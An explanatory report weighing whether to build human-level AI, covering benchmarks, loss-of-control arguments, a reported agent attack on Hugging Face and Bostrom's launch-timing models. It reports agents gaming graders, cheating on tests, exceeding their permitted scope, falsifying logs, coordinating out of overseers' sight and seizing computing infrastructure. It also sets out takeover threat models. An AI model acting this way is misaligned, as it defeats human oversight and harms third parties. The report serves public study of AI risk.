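# Should humanity build machines that match human perception and decision-making?

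## What is human-level perception and decision-making, and how close are machines?

Ethicists and, more recently, legislators have debated whether people should build machines that perceive and decide as well as humans do. Computer scientists have pursued such machines since the mid-twentieth century. Supporters expect them to speed up medicine and science and to take over much ordinary work. Opponents mainly fear that people would lose control of them, but those who share this fear disagree about whether it calls for careful research or a ban. Anyone defending one of these positions has to explain what "as well as humans do" means and how much of it machines can already do.

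### Perceiving and deciding

Perception means turning sensor data into a usable account of the world, and decision-making means choosing actions under uncertainty to achieve a goal. The research group Epoch AI defines autonomous robots as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control. This definition excludes most industrial robots now in use, which follow a script or a remote operator's commands.

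A nurse on a night shift sees on a monitor that a patient's blood oxygen has dropped to 84%. The patient may be failing, or the clip on his finger may have slipped. The first step is perception, in which the nurse looks at the colour of his lips, counts his breaths, glances at the clip, and estimates that there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the drop is real.

Now she has to decide whether to call the emergency team. Suppose a needless call causes 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency causes 100. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Calling has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should call, even though she thinks the alarm is probably false. In general, a decision-maker of this kind picks the act *a* with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of P(*s*) × H(*a*, *s*) over the possible states of the world *s*. Here P(*s*) is the probability of state *s*,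 which comes from perception, and H(*a*, *s*) is the harm of act *a* in that state, which depends on the decision-maker's aim.

A nurse with excellent eyesight but a poor sense of the consequences would still get this wrong. Perception and decision-making also overlap, because she can reseat the clip and look again, and people decide where to look based on what they expect to learn. Machines do badly at some tasks of this kind, as the test results below show.

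### Human level as a profile

A nurse reads charts, calculates doses, and remembers what a patient told her days earlier, and like everyone, she is better at some of these tasks than others. A definition of "human-level" therefore has to specify which abilities count and whom the machine is compared with. In the rest of this report, a human-level machine is one that perceives and decides about as well as a capable person across most tasks, which excludes a program that only plays chess, however well it plays.

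The usual name for this goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. From it they take ten broad abilities, give each a weight of ten points, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. They scored two OpenAI models:

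| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
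| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and scanning images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Machines with very different abilities could score 57, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total. A system that scored 90 but got nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also describe workarounds that hide the gaps. For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model enormous amounts of text at once, which works for an afternoon's task but scales badly to weeks of accumulated experience. The nurse's Monday conversation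 is a small example of what gets lost.

How much one weak ability should lower the overall score is a matter of choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, and replaces the plain average with a family of averages whose exponent sets how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. With an exponent of one, which gives the plain average, GPT-5 scores 57%. With an exponent of zero, which gives the geometric mean, it scores zero because it has a zero in one domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the systems researchers tested in 2025 do not pass if parity means parity across the full profile of abilities.

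Those scores are for models that are now well behind the leaders. The definition also deliberately excludes physical abilities, so a machine could score 100 and still be unable to turn a patient over in bed.

### Where machines stand in late 2026

Language models have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow, but they still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 prompts that most people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. In one, the model must count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

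The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time and a hundred in a row about 5%. The researchers chose questions that a model had gotten wrong, so the 3% error rate can't be used to estimate error rates in ordinary work. Still, a machine replacing a nurse who reads monitors all night would need to be right many times in a row.

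Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides sight into 21 abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright on 11 of them. Yet the best score by any model was only 45.3% for recognising text in images and 50% for visual reasoning.

The gap is widest when the viewer has to search an image piece by piece, as the nurse does when checking lips, chest and clip. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models scored 10.6%. The test is small, with 85 items. It also dates from July, before the current models, so the gap may have narrowed since, though models would have had to improve a great deal to close it.

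In *FlowBench* (2026), people scored 71.3% on questions about which objects are near each other, and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that machine sight isn't simply a worse version of human sight.

Forecasting provides a clean test of one part of decision-making, the ability to estimate how likely future events are. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. On a separate benchmark, the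 Forecasting Research Institute finds that AI models have likely matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Decisions, however, require conditional forecasts. The nurse wants to know what will happen if she raises the oxygen and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there would not guess how AI now compares with the average smart person on conditional questions, but they thought it was still worse than the best human forecasters.

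AI agents make longer chains of decisions, pursuing a task through many steps of their own with software or other tools. The evaluation group METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are further behind on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

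People disagree about how seriously to take the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that increasing the horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

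Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks and so greatly overstate what agents do in real work. His main evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that agents alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. This suggests that agents have a 50% chance of success on tasks somewhere near that length, far short of 27 hours. Naam seems right that agents can do less than benchmarks suggest, at least for this kind of work. But the completion rate had doubled from 23% in March, which is poor evidence for a plateau.

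Agents have made similar progress on paid work outside the laboratories. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Machines lag most in physical control, but general-purpose models have made progress even there. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Much depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that can already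 move the robot.

Machines now match people in forecasting and in some spatial judgments, and are well ahead of most people in mathematics, but they remain behind in close visual search, consistency and open-ended judgment. If they caught up in their weak areas, they would presumably keep their lead in the strong ones, and would then exceed any single person overall. Deciding whether to build human-level machines therefore partly means deciding whether to go further, towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next, more capable AI, could shorten the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

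### Early warnings and possible answers

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. This worry is now called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot step in once a machine is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. His concern is the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

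The most permissive answer is to let developers build freely, under the same laws that apply to any other product. Scientific caution means continuing the research while letting its speed, scale and use depend on what researchers have shown to be safe. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium is a temporary halt, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A prohibition is a binding rule against building a class of machine, and it can be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. Relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's term from 2000, means giving up a line of research because of its dangers, which researchers could do without any law.

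In practice, the positions people hold overlap. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats pacing and an outright pause as separate options, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. That is a conditional moratorium. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, calls for a prohibition with conditions for lifting it. Apart from the force of law, it is hard to say how the two proposals differ on paper.

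Taken literally, "forbid it until someone shows it is safe" and "permit it only if someone shows it is safe" allow building in the same circumstances, though they sound like opposites. American law on new medicines fits either description, because a company may not sell a drug until the regulator accepts evidence that it is safe and works.

Real policies differ in what they allow while the evidence is unsettled. American companies can sell most dietary supplements without prior approval, and the regulator has to show a danger before removing one. If a policy of "caution" lets developers carry on until an evaluator finds something wrong, it works like the rule for supplements. If it makes them wait for a positive finding, it works like the rule for drugs, and a supporter of conditional prohibition can object to little except who makes the finding and how much evidence is enough. The precautionary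 principle, a family of rules holding that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm, favors waiting. But waiting also delays or prevents whatever good the machines would have done.

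## How could people lose control of such machines?

The case for waiting rests mainly on the fear that people would lose control of human-level machines and never get it back. Nobody has to build a malicious machine for that to happen. The argument that well-meaning developers could get there by accident goes roughly like this:

1. Training gives a machine aims that nobody can fully specify or inspect.
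2. Almost any aim gives a machine reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. People can copy a human-level machine, run it fast and put it to work on AI research.
4. So a small mismatch between the machine's aims and theirs can outgrow their power to correct it.

Here, an "aim" means only a stable tendency to choose actions that lead to a certain outcome. A chess program has an aim in this sense. The argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious or want things the way people do.

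### Aims that nobody can inspect

A model's aims come from its training rather than from code its developers write. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a hospital trains a machine this way to watch a ward at night, and the grader scores it on the patients' charts each morning. A machine that aims to keep the patients well will score highly, but so will one that aims to make the charts look good. The two may behave identically until they get a chance to alter a chart, and nobody can yet reliably read an aim from the numbers inside a model. Human graders don't remove the problem, because they can only reward what looks right to them.

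*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such aims apart. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of the same version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

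A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. More training had made the model more closely follow what the grader rewarded, against what it had learned about its developers' wishes.

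The companies give released models safety training, and o3 is well behind the current leading models, so these rates are weak evidence about today's products. But safety training also uses graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks whatever its aim, so the training has nothing to correct.

### Reasons to gain resources and stay on

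The ward machine can't keep the charts looking good or the patients well if the hospital switches it off. It needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, because staying on helps with both aims. More computing power or wider access to hospital records would help with both too. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show drives of this kind unless their designers counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea instrumental convergence.

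A simple count shows why the claim covers "almost any" aim. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its aim gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, shutdown has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking highest, so 90% of such aims favour staying on. With *n* outcomes open to a running machine, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 100% as *n* grows. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

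Those results concern machines that choose perfectly. They also describe proportions across a broad range of possible aims, but developers don't pick aims at random. Among other things, developers train models to stop when told to, and if that works, the machine belongs to the 10%. The mathematics supports the narrower claim that if training fails to produce the intended aim, the machine will probably end up with one that gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

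Some real agents exceed their limits in pursuit of a task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its permitted scope and hid something about what it had done, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

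The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the cases as the most interesting from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its own models, so a company that discloses more looks worse. METR also had access to the internal models of four companies, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

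### Copies, speed and the intelligence explosion

Each new nurse needs years of training, but a company that has trained one human-level machine can run as many copies as its computers allow. Suppose each copy works around the clock at five times human speed. In a calendar week it does 168 × 5 = 840 hours of work, or 21 forty-hour weeks, so 100,000 copies do the work of 2.1 million people. These figures are invented, but the argument doesn't require a machine cleverer than a person, so it applies to human-level machines as well as to superintelligence.

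In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

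Good assumed that each improvement would lead quickly to the next. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the first doubling of their ability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24 months however many doublings there are. (In general the limit is *T*/(1 − *f*), where *T* is the time for the first doubling and *f*, which must be below 1, is the ratio of each doubling time to the last.) If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is fast but steady. If each takes one and a half times as long as the last, progress slows down, even though the machines are improving themselves. So recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the AI systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder, and physical limits would eventually end the explosion.

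Until AI does all the research, the work left to humans also limits how fast the research can go. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. For example, if coding took half of a team's time, even instant coding would only double the team's output.

Outsiders rarely see data on how fast AI research is accelerating, because most of the research happens inside companies. Anthropic gave METR access to such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were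 nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but is very unsure of that number.

Infobae also reports two reasons the true speed-up could be smaller. The benchmark index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those polls very little weight. Readers also can't check much of the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up.

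Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That estimate is weak because a single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether doubling times will keep shrinking. Adding AI labour to a human research staff would speed up the work once even if every later improvement were harder than the last. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Still, the doubling surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

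### When correction fails

Developers routinely correct faulty models by identifying the fault, retraining the model and testing it again. This process may not be enough if the fault stays hidden, if the machine does lasting harm before anyone reacts, or if the machine interferes with the repair.

A machine that aims at high scores is likely to pass the tests that should reveal this fault. Faster machines also leave people less time to react. A human team might take a week to notice a problem, and in that week each of the imaginary copies above gets through 21 weeks of work. When AI systems write and check the code for their successors, a flaw in one generation can weaken the checks on the next. Penalties for cheating don't reliably help. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more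 cleverly.

Of the four premises, the claim about aims has the best support, because researchers can now measure the mismatch in experiments. People can copy software, and AI clearly helps with AI research, but an intelligence explosion is still a conjecture. The claim about resources has been proved for ideal machines, but real ones have so far behaved this way only occasionally. The claim that a mismatch can grow too large to correct has the weakest support, because there is no documented case of people permanently losing control of an AI system. The lack of such cases is somewhat reassuring, but the record would look much the same if a few agents had gone entirely unnoticed.

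### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest documented case began in July 2026, during a test in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

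METR, working with Redwood Research, found that the agents already had the answers that early accounts said they wanted to steal. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the specified weakness, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their logs and disqualify any agent that had got its answer improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

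The agents were well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. They also researched ways to falsify their logs, and METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so some details may be wrong.

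OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop any of this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

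### How cheating spreads among agents

Few of the 700 agents could have come up with the attack independently, so the behaviour must have spread. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how easily cheating spreads (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Each agent had to write a program that would be run against several tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

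When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

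Some of the results are encouraging. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat. Warnings worked well in teams where no record showed approval of the cheat. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 cheated after a second warning. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

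Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. These conditions resemble the July test more than they resemble most work. The gap between 7% and 94% is still a problem for anyone who relies on correction, because developers mostly test models one at a time, and a model that passes alone can behave quite differently in a group.

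### How close was it to a takeover?

Experts disagreed about loss of control well before the July attack. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), says that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared the attack with the publicly known cheating of six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She judged that the attack was more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she has in mind, agents would set up a hidden group inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. In late August she expected frontier agents to be able to set up such a group within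 about six months. No scale exists for measuring distance to a takeover, so "more than half" is best read as a warning about the next jump of the same size. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* quotes her saying that such a jump could be very dangerous.

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The agents also seem to have lacked at least one ability, since METR judged that keeping a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents in its list of incidents.

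Sceptics rightly point out that the agents were after a test score and not power, but the argument predicts that machines will seek power for the sake of some other aim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A better reply is that a test score gives an agent a reason to seize computers during the test, but little reason to keep them afterwards. The danger then depends largely on whether training keeps producing aims that end with the task, which may become harder to count on as companies train agents on work that lasts for weeks.

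The reduced safeguards matter more. Defense One quotes an OpenAI statement that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's production settings. A drop that large would make an ordinary user's agent far safer than the ones in the test, but the number of attacks also depends on how many agents are running. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If people run a hundred times as many under production settings, or a few million, the expected number of break-ins is about the same. Companies also need to test models without safeguards to find out what the models can do, so some unrestricted agents will always be running inside the laboratories.

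The damage was small. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. However, the agents had no reason to cause damage, so the lack of it is weak evidence of what they could have done. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) describes two other incidents, an attack by OpenAI agents on a software repository in May and a case from January in which an early version of an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system.

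Some critics object mainly to how people tell the story. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called OpenAI's first announcement primarily a public-relations story. He thinks OpenAI stresses danger because danger implies power, which attracts investors. That is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement, but it is less persuasive against METR, which took no payment for its investigation (though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models) and found much that embarrassed the company. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, approvingly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who complains about a viral summary that described "secret AI civilizations". But Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better ways to test and contain them.

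The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the whole argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expect people to keep control during that time and to spend more and more of their working hours controlling AI. They also argue that a machine has to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that badly misread its instructions would fail early.

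Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning works well for a machine that misunderstands what people want, but less well for one that understands perfectly and aims at the score, because that machine would do well in the minor roles. Slow adoption also gave no protection in July, when the agents attacked from inside a laboratory before anyone had adopted the stronger of the two models. However, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an AI system needs more than intelligence to gain power.

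Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay says that known methods of control would have prevented the July attack, which makes it look more like the result of negligence than a limit on what people can control. It also says that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods. The essay is cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability. Cotra, who expects extremely rapid gains, is much less optimistic. As for the models that existed in July, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the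 company's early-warning threshold.

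## How much risk would the benefits justify?

The risk of catastrophe from building human-level machines has to be weighed against the deaths such machines might prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up.

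Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, instead compares the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Unlike a patient who gains years of life by surviving surgery, a player who survives Russian roulette gains nothing. Which comparison fits better depends on how large and how likely the benefits are.

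### Benefits so far and benefits to come

AI has already brought large benefits in mathematics. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of its agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can solve major problems, but they say a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

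Better hurricane forecasts help people more directly. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and an extra day matters a lot when a city has to evacuate. But because the model only forecasts storms, its success is a good reason to build other specialised systems and only a weak reason to build a human-level machine.

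The largest benefits are still predictions. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. Nobody has yet achieved such rejuvenation. According to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes AI will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom doubts that systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people.

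He also expects superintelligence to protect people from other dangers, such as war and engineered viruses. If it did, delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* therefore concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. On average, they have about 40 years left. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, which would raise life expectancy to about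 1,400 years.

Let *x* be the probability of failure. The expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

On these assumptions, a launch that was 96% likely to kill everyone would still lengthen the average life. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the acceptable risk of death would be at most 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it added four years, the limit would be 9%. The 97% limit therefore comes from the assumed 1,400 years rather than from any fact about AI.

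Bostrom treats the 1,400 years as certain once a launch succeeds. If success instead brought a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years and otherwise brought 60, the average would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60 = 194 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 79%. The one-in-ten chance contributes 140 of those 194 years, provided that a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as next year.

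### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best date. In this model, people die at a rate *m*₀ each year before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. A launch today would fail with probability *p*₀, and safety work shrinks that probability at a steady rate *r*. The expected remaining life with a launch after *t* years is

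*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years of life that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The time it takes to get there is *t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*), which agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

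For example, suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Then *r* = −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.223. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, *p*\* = 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8%. The best delay is therefore 3.2 years, the time the risk takes to fall from 20% to 9.8%. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,169.

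Each year of waiting removes a fifth of the remaining risk, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, before the launch. The first year removes about four percentage points of risk, so waiting is worthwhile. After three years, the risk is low enough that another year would remove only about two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on the web forum LessWrong includes a table of best delays. For an initial risk of 20%, it gives 8.1 months if the risk falls by 10% a year and 2.6 years if it falls by 50%. It has no entry for 20% a year, and 3.2 years may look wrong because it is longer than both. But when safety work is slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is fast, the job is soon done, so the longest delays come in between. The formula reproduces both entries. (A LessWrong reader who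 recoded the model found one mistake elsewhere in the table, 14.3 years where it should have 31.4.)

### Years that count for less

Many people value a year of life less the further in the future it is. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as one today.

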